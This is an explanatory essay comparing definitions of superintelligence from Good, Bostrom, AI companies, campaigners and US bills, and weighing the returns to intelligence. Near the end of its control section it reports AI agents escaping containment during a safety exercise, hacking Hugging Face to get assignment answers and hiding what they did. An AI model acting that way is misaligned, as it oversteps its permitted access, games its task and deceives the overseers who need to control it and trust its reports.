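# Do AI researchers and developers share an understanding of what superintelligence would entail?

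## The word "superintelligence" and what agreement about it would require

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of mental ability that greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term to a wide readership. Several large AI developers now name it as their goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta later adopted the term, and in November 2025 Microsoft set up a superintelligence team, as Fortune (2025) reported.

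When two people both use the word "superintelligence", that is weak evidence that they mean the same thing. Two executives may use the word for different machines, and two researchers with the same machine in mind may expect quite different things from it. Knowing where the word came from and how much its definition specifies helps to tell these cases apart.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War and helped build and program some of the first electrical computers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, described a machine good enough to design a better machine, and an "explosion" that would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good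 thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Later writers quote the version that Good published six years afterwards. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines the machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than its human designers. It could therefore design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research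 that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

The argument depends heavily on the word "all". A machine that outclassed everyone at law, medicine and poetry but was mediocre at designing machines would not start the process. The argument also has no premise about how much each machine would improve on the last. Each might be only slightly better, or take longer to build, and the series could then level off even though every machine improved on its predecessor. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition implies only that improvement could continue past the human level, not how fast or how far it would go.

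Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

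Good's 1965 paper says that the machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is the paper's most famous sentence, but many writers leave out the proviso. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* includes it, and also describes a short biography, found among Good's papers, that Good wrote of himself in the third person in 1998 to accompany a computing award. The biography recalled the paper's opening sentence, about the survival of man, and said that Good now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The correction did not change his definition of the machine.

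### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom first defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. The threshold is close to Good's. The main change is from "machine" to "intellect", since Bostrom did not want to specify what it was made of. It could be a single computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. He also left open whether it is conscious.

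Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do many things that no individual can, but he reasoned that they are not intellects and that they are much worse than a single brain at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

The 2014 book defines superintelligence slightly differently, as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition tentatively, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It drops the phrase "best human brains", so a reader must decide whether the comparison is with a typical person, the best specialist in each field, or everyone working together. It also doesn't quantify "greatly" or "virtually all". These choices are reasonable for a philosopher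 marking out a topic, but they make the definition less helpful for judging whether a particular system qualifies.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, distinguished weak superintelligence, which is a human-like mind running faster, from strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively better. A human mind running a thousand times faster than a brain could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. But no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and some people suspect that a mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's. Bostrom added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

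The 2014 book has three forms:

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. To such a mind the outside world would seem very slow.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that divide into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- *Quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, and need not be quicker than a human at the rest.

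The collective form is a little hard to square with the earlier exclusion of companies, but the two are compatible if a collective must outperform people at nearly everything, including conversation, which no existing company does. The forms differ in what they can do directly, but Bostrom also argued that this matters less in the long run than it seems to, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

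Much of the present disagreement is between two senses of the word that cut across all three. In the *strong sense*, superintelligence is a mind so far above the human level that it can get around the obstacles that hold back human science and institutions. In the *limited sense*, it is a great many fast copies of something at or somewhat above the best human level, still limited by experiments, law and physical work. For example, a mind running at a thousand times human speed still has to wait for a cell culture to grow, unless it is intelligent enough to get the answer without one. The strong and limited senses differ in what the mind can get done, whereas Bostrom's weak and strong superintelligence differ in what the mind is like.

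### Artificial general intelligence, and the change of vocabulary

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches a human across most cognitive tasks. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) traces an early use to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997. The researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term in the early 2000s to describe a system that could learn to reliably do any cognitive task that "a competent human can". Others have since raised the standard from a competent person to an expert in every field, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the companies' definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average of everybody.

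Superintelligence is usually pictured as the top of a ladder. Narrow AI does a few things well, AGI does most things about as well as a person, and superintelligence does practically everything better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* sets out this ladder in order to criticise it, and the doubt that intelligence has a single scale deserves to be taken seriously. Even without that doubt, the ladder conflates how general a system is with how capable it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees these as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas also observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. The confusion is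 less surprising given that the pioneers of AGI always expected it to lead to superintelligence; Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Academic usage is also inconsistent. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often treats AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as interchangeable. They propose making ultraintelligence a separate level, at which a system can improve its own architecture. But Good derived self-improvement from his definition of ultraintelligence, so a definition that includes it assumes the conclusion of his argument.

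One reason companies that used to talk about AGI now talk about superintelligence is contractual. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, had a clause that would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, so using the term loosely had become risky. Goldman reported in August 2025 that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

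Another reason is that the term "AGI" had lost its usefulness. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not a super-useful term", and the company's GPT-5 model then disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. Toner, a writer on AI policy, argues that the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways.

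A company that thinks it has already reached AGI needs another goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But teams with "superintelligence" in their names are older than Astra, so this cannot be how the shift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" began. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as saying that AGI no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI is a marketing term.

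Critics say much the same of "superintelligence," the term replacing "AGI." Fortune judged talk of superintelligence better marketing than science. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman that Altman's retreat from the term "AGI" was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models.

The contractual explanation fits the timing best. In an earlier column, Siegler noted that Altman began to prefer "superintelligence" as AGI became a point of open tension with Microsoft. This connection is an observer's inference from the sequence of events, and Siegler added that Altman had lately gone back to saying "AGI" quite often. More importantly, none of these explanations requires any change in what the engineers were trying to build.

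### Four things to agree or disagree about

The question of whether researchers and developers share an understanding of superintelligence could be about any of four things. The first is what a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent (the threshold). The second is how people would build it, whether by enlarging present systems, finding new methods or letting AI do the research (the route). The third is what it could do once it existed, and how quickly (the consequences). The fourth is whether anyone should build it (desirability).

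Two researchers could accept Bostrom's 2014 definition, and agree on which imaginable systems would meet it, but still disagree about how to build superintelligence, how quickly it would change the world, and whether anyone should build it. One might expect larger versions of today's models to get there, think clinical trials and building permits would delay its effects for years, and want it as soon as possible. The other might think it needs a method nobody has found, expect it to make most of those delays irrelevant within months, and want governments to forbid it.

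When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they gave everyone the same threshold, a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided familiar terms that might have put people off, though one expert replied that he or she could not tell what a typical human is. Even with a shared threshold, the answers differed. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% thought that copying a whole human brain in software was one of the approaches that might contribute most to building such a machine, while none of the field's most-cited authors did. The conference group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching the threshold, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors. The average probability they gave to an existential catastrophe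 for humanity in the long run was 24% in the conference group and 8% among the most-cited authors.

The samples were small, with groups of 72 and 29 people, and the data are too old to show what people believe now. But the gaps between the groups are large, and it is hard to attribute them to different definitions because the questionnaire gave everyone the same one.

Bostrom's definition makes this kind of partial agreement easy because it specifies only the threshold for superintelligence. He deliberately left open how it would be implemented and whether it would be conscious, and the definition doesn't cover its effects. In his 1998 paper he also argues that AIs would help to build better AIs, and that people would probably go ahead with superintelligence even without a guarantee of safety, but a reader can reject both claims and keep the definition. An engineer who expects a very good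 research assistant can therefore accept it, and so can a campaigner who expects human extinction. This is a large part of why so many people accept the definition, and it means that we can infer little about their other beliefs from their acceptance.

The four are not wholly independent. If the threshold includes skill at designing AI, as Good's did, then any system that meets it has some capacity to improve itself. The route may also affect the consequences, since a developer who gets there by running millions of copies of a roughly human-level system has, at least at first, something closer to superintelligence in the limited sense than in the strong one. And a disagreement about desirability can turn out to be about the threshold. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence in the strong sense and someone who wants to build it in the limited sense will sound like opponents, and may be,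 but they are talking about different systems.

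## What companies, campaigners and legislators say it means

A definition of superintelligence mostly sets a threshold, so agreement should be easiest to check by comparing thresholds. Companies, campaigners and legislators have published short definitions, often in similar words. The simplest way to compare them is to describe one machine and see which definitions it meets.

Suppose a company runs one million copies of an AI. Each copy equals the best human expert in every field that people can practise at a desk, such as tax law, software engineering or theoretical physics, and works ten times as fast as a person. The copies can talk to people and to one another, but they have no robots, so a human has to do anything physical. Together they are a fairly pure case of superintelligence in the limited sense, because some living person is as good as they are in any one field, but nobody is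 that good in all of them.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

The most exact definition from a developer comes from Google's AI laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all domains of human activity. It compares an ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

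The imaginary experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task. The experts could not do this in ten years with 2010 technology.

In the same paper, Genewein and colleagues consider another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They reject this definition, partly because it could be much harder to meet. They also think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would have nothing left to do, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

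Their informal definitions lean on a formal measure of intelligence that two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent, written π, by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment with a rule for giving rewards, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the score. The agent with the highest possible score is a mathematical construction called AIXI, which no computer could run.

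Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because K is uncomputable, and Genewein and colleagues don't give a number for AGI or ASI. They use the measure to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so a paper about getting from AGI to ASI needs no sharp boundary between them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system counts as ASI.

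They also concede that a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't surpass them, would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. A single copy from the million experts falls between the two.

### The other developers

OpenAI has used at least two definitions. In a May 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used the term to mean AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts' skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In a policy paper of April 2026 the company described superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

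The newer version is harder to apply because it does not specify which AI the humans have. If they have an ordinary chatbot from a few years earlier, the standard is not much higher than "better than the smartest humans". If they can use the system being judged, they can always do at least as well as it does alone, so no system could ever qualify.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly avoids the word "superintelligence". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. It has no body, but it could operate existing laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which Amodei summed up as "a country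 of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's description has since become more demanding in places. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, repeats the earlier definition but also describes an imagined country of fifty million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate. Someone excellent at everything could fairly easily be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, since a laureate in chemistry is usually not an excellent lawyer. Being much more capable than every laureate is harder, because the comparison presumably includes the laureate's own field.

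Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave two different accounts of superintelligence on the same day in July 2025. In a public letter, he promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals, including being a better friend. He didn't specify how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. On a call with investors, he said that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, this is one of the most demanding definitions any company has given. The assistant described in the letter wouldn't need to meet it, because an assistant can know a person's diary and friendships without being better than everyone at physics.

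Microsoft calls its version "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, introduced in November 2025 as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Suleyman wanted systems that stay within limits, solve particular problems and tend to specialise, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. One example was "medical superintelligence", which would perform at expert level across the whole range of diagnosis.

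This conflicts with DeepMind's definition, so Microsoft could announce a superintelligence that DeepMind would not count as one. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Medicine is a much broader field than Go, but a system that was superhuman only in medicine would still fail their test, and Nick Bostrom's too.

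Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, announced in June 2024 that its one goal and one product would be "a safe superintelligence", but did not define the term. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a system that could learn any job, like an exceptionally bright teenager who is keen to start, rather than one that could already do every job. On this account, superintelligence depends on how well a system learns, so a new system could qualify while knowing less about accounting than a junior accountant.

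Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in June 2025 that digital superintelligence is "smarter than any human at anything". He has also forecast a later stage at which AI is smarter than all of humanity combined.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba has been the most explicit. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was an ASI that improves itself and comprehensively surpasses humans. Wu includes self-improvement in the definition, whereas I. J. Good tried to derive it from the machine's other abilities.

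Patel's own threshold is lower than most of these. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030, which it describes as AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". A system that only matched those experts would therefore qualify.

### The campaigners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of steering and prediction problem. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular result. They limit the comparison to problems where it is possible to do much better than people. Careful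 players never lose at noughts and crosses, for example, so no mind could be much better at it than they are.

The book's definition of superintelligence differs from Bostrom's mainly in explaining what such a mind would be good at. The definition does not include the title's forecast of what the mind would do if people built it with anything like current methods.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has attracted far more supporters than the book. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the demand in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

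The Statement defines superintelligence in its preamble, which attributes to "many leading AI companies" the goal of building AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This reasonably describes what Musk and Zuckerberg have said, but it fits the others less well. Amodei's powerful AI need only be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and Suleyman presented Microsoft's plan as an alternative to what the campaigners have in mind. A company could therefore reply that the Statement describes somebody else's project, although that reply would be awkward if the company's research team had "superintelligence" in its name.

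### The legislators

A law on superintelligence needs a definition that courts can apply before anyone has seen one. Members of the US Congress have tried to write such a definition in two bills.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a federal testing programme. According to LegisLetter's guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would examine AI that can run unsupervised for long periods, is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and might rewrite itself to escape human control. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, also calls for plans in case superintelligence seems likely to arise, and lists "potential nationalization" among the options.

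The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Its definition appears to have changed in September 2026 between the announcement and the introduced bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to press accounts, the introduced version is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also gives the threshold as "exceeds".

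The change matters because the announced version covered any system that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, which is what most people call AGI. It would therefore have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Brockman has said that OpenAI reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, which was about to go on sale when the sponsors announced the ban. If he is right, the announced version would have permanently banned that product.

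Under a separate test in both versions, a system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the introduced bill adds humanity's destruction. The announced version counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment. This test does not require general intelligence, so a program that excelled only at designing pathogens might qualify, though it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

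The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence if they have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill's six characteristics also include the ability to hack and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new federal department had written rules for it. Individuals could face up to twenty years in prison.

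Critics object that the precursor list would outlaw AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' press release, in which they say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Those are two of the six listed traits, and a model needs only one to fall under the ban. The magazine also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in that way.

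Reason seems to be right about the wording, but whether this is a flaw depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders compares the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff and says it should hit the brakes. Someone who believes that will not mind if a ban catches the current models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, which also fits the wording, since a program that reads X-rays has none of these traits. The definition of a precursor raises a more awkward problem, because deciding which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence requires predicting how people will build it, and researchers disagree about that.

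Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI companies, opposed the Act on other grounds. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) argues that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Marcus would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and wants an AI agency. Some people inside the companies support the Act. Cappelletti quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

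President Donald Trump uses the word much more loosely. At the United Nations in September 2026, he proposed calling AI in general "superintelligence", arguing that "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Under this usage, every chatbot would count as a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI.

### How the million experts fare

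The table applies each definition as literally as its wording allows. "Undecided" means that the definition's wording does not settle the answer, or that the answer depends on facts missing from the description of the system.

| Whose definition | What it requires | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in about a tenth of the time | Undecided | They have far more labour, but some problems need slow physical experiments |
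| OpenAI, 2023 | Exceeds experts in most domains, with the output of a huge corporation | Meets | The best expert in a field exceeds the ordinary ones, and there are a million copies |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Outperforms the smartest humans who have AI to help them | Undecided | It depends on which AI the humans have |
| Anthropic ("powerful AI") | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, with millions of fast copies | Meets | The description is nearly the same |
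| Meta, to investors | Surpasses human intelligence in every way | Fails | Each copy only ties with the best specialist |
| Microsoft | Very advanced, kept within limits and in people's service | Undecided | Nothing settles who controls the copies |
| Safe Superintelligence | No published threshold | Undecided | There is nothing to apply |
| Musk (xAI) | Smarter than any human at anything | Fails | A tie in a single field is enough to fail |
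| Alibaba | Improves itself and surpasses humans comprehensively | Undecided | They could do AI research, but "humans" might mean typical people or the best |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | Meets, for desk work | A tie counts |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Much more capable than any human at almost all prediction and steering | Undecided | One copy fails, while all of them together might pass |
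| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Undecided | Again, it depends on whether the copies count as one system |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Autonomous, matches humans in most domains, may modify itself to escape control | Undecided | They have the ability, but perhaps not access to their own code |
| Sanders and Casar, as announced | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Meets | A tie counts |
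| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably meets | They far exceed a typical person, though not every specialist |

So the million experts meet five of the fifteen definitions, more or less clearly, and fail two. The other eight do not settle the matter. That is a poor result, given that companies are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence and legislators want to make building it a crime. Many of the definitions would give the same result for a more extreme system, such as a single mind that could out-think every specialist on Earth in the specialist's own field. They give different results for systems near the best human level, which developers will probably reach first.

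Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligent AI must surpass the best humans or only match them. An AI that equals the best human mathematician meets Patel's definition but not Musk's, although being slightly better would make little difference to someone who wanted a theorem proved.

Whether to count one copy or all of them matters more. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and if all the copies count, the million experts can do far more work than the human group. Over ten years, 10,000 people supply 100,000 years of expert work, and nearly 100,000 people would supply nearly a million. The copies supply ten million years of work in one calendar year, somewhere between ten and a hundred times as much. Each copy also does ten years of thinking in that year, so it has time for a chain of reasoning that would take one person a decade.

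This should be enough to beat the human group on a problem in mathematics or software, if the copies coordinate well. It may not be enough when the work can't be divided, since a million minds of equal ability do not add up to one mind of much greater ability. The copies would also fail on a problem that needs eight years of field trials, because they have only one calendar year to run them. DeepMind's definition covers virtually all tasks, so whether the copies meet it depends on how many tasks, like the field trials, can't be sped up.

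Counting all the copies also conflicts with Musk's order of events, in which AI becomes smarter than any human before it becomes smarter than everyone combined. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. The million experts, working at ten times human speed, would do more hours of research than all of them and do it better on average. Yet the system would be no smarter than the best human in any field, so it would not have reached Musk's first stage.

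The lack of robots doesn't affect the verdict under several of the definitions, because they mention only cognitive performance. It matters most under wording such as Meta's "in every way" and Patel's "every field", which could include surgery. Genewein and colleagues' definition falls in between, because it requires ASI to be superhuman in virtually all domains of human activity, but their paper leaves out forecasts about robotics.

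### Who it serves and who controls it

Some of the companies' terms for superintelligence, such as "personal", "humanist" and "safe", describe its purpose more than its capability. Imagine that Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic each owned the million experts. Meta might give every user a share of the copies to use as they liked. Microsoft might assign some to medicine and some to energy, with firm limits on what they could do unsupervised. Anthropic might set large numbers of them to work together on biology, a use Amodei discusses at length in his 2024 essay. The products would be very different, but the companies would still agree on the threshold for superintelligence.

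Zuckerberg's letter shows how easily political disagreements about superintelligence get mixed up with disagreements about its definition. He contrasts Meta's plan with that of others in the industry who, he says, want superintelligence directed centrally towards automating all valuable work, with everyone else living on handouts from the output. This is a political disagreement about who should own the machines and decide what they do. Whether Zuckerberg is right about it doesn't depend on how superintelligence is defined.

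Purpose and threshold are sometimes connected. Suleyman's limits on autonomy would change the machine itself, because a system that waits for human approval at every important step loses much of the benefit of its speed. A copy that does ten hours of thinking in one hour but then waits a day for a signature finishes later than a human colleague who doesn't need one. If Microsoft kept its limits, it might get considerably less from a million expert-level copies than a competitor without them would.

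The most serious confusion is over whether superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. Sen. Bernie Sanders worries that something smarter than human beings could act independently of human control. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". If being uncontrollable is part of what the word means, then "humanist superintelligence" and "safe superintelligence" are contradictions, and Microsoft and Sutskever are pursuing something impossible. If the word refers only to ability, whether people could control such a system is an open engineering question, and the two companies are betting that they could.

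The evidence about loss of control also comes from systems well below everyone's threshold for superintelligence except Trump's. Sanders's announcement cited an incident involving OpenAI agents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of them escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. If such agents can already get out of control, loss of control is a poor test of superintelligence, though it may still be a reason for regulation.

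The Act's wording focuses less on control than its sponsors' speeches do. The Act would ban a system that exceeded humans in most domains even if every expert agreed that people could switch it off at any time. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow such a system if the public supported it. Its drafters evidently think a controllable superintelligence is at least conceivable, and on that point they are closer to Sutskever than to Sanders.

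## How much could intelligence beyond the human level achieve?

The million experts cannot speed up an eight-year field trial. A single mind in their place, as far above the best scientist as that scientist is above a child, might also have to wait eight years, or it might get the answer from existing data or devise a one-month test that would settle the matter. Which of these seems more likely depends on the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more someone can achieve by adding intelligence while everything else stays fixed.

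People who use "superintelligence" in the strong sense expect the returns to greater intelligence to stay high far above the human level, while those who use it in the limited sense expect them to fall because something other than intelligence starts to limit what can be achieved. Both views are compatible with AI becoming much smarter than any human.

### The case for high returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish two levels of AI in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for their book. A "superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though people might still beat it at a few tasks. A "superintelligent" AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. This second definition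 is more demanding than the book's, which compares the AI only with individual humans. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would have to be that capable to cause human extinction, and the takeover in their book starts with an AI only slightly smarter than people.

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, call the higher level "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning an AI overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. One objection there was that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. That seems right, so the term describes an outcome, and anyone who uses it still has to show that enough intelligence would produce that outcome.

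One argument that intelligence beyond the human level could achieve a great deal starts from the differences between people. All human brains weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, yet some people can solve problems that others could not solve in a lifetime. If modest differences between such similar organs matter this much, it would be surprising if the best human brain were close to the limit of what is possible. Machines are also free of the physical constraints on brains. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its chips could become much more efficient. By one rough estimate, which may be a little high, an Nvidia A100 chip uses ten million times the minimum energy physically required for ordinary computation.

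This is a good argument that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. It is a weaker argument that such minds would achieve much more, because a mind far above the human level could still lack something else it needs. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

The comparison with chimpanzees bears more directly on the returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger, and only humans build rockets, centrifuges and cities. Better laboratories would not enable chimpanzees to do the same. But a human who grew up alone in a forest would not build a rocket either. Engineers inherit what thousands of generations learned, much of it by trying things, so their advantage over chimpanzees comes from a lot of past experimentation as well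 as intelligence.

People who expect high returns also think that humans make poor use of the data they have. RobertM, a developer and administrator of LessWrong, notes that scientific institutions have failed to work out important details of how some very common illnesses spread, and to pass on some of the details they did work out. A more radical version is that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so a powerful enough mind could in principle deduce the rest. But the laws describe how things change, not what is there to begin with, so nobody could deduce from them what a dog is. A more defensible claim is that a superintelligence would need some new data, but much less than a human scientist would. This is plausible, though nobody knows how much less.

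### The case for diminishing returns

The best-known case for the limited sense comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei thinks that very intelligent AI will put scientists in a similar position, with plenty of intelligence and not enough of the things that go with it:

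- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Data.* More intelligence may not help if nobody has made the relevant measurements.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny errors grow until they ruin any forecast.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or hurt people to go faster.
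- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

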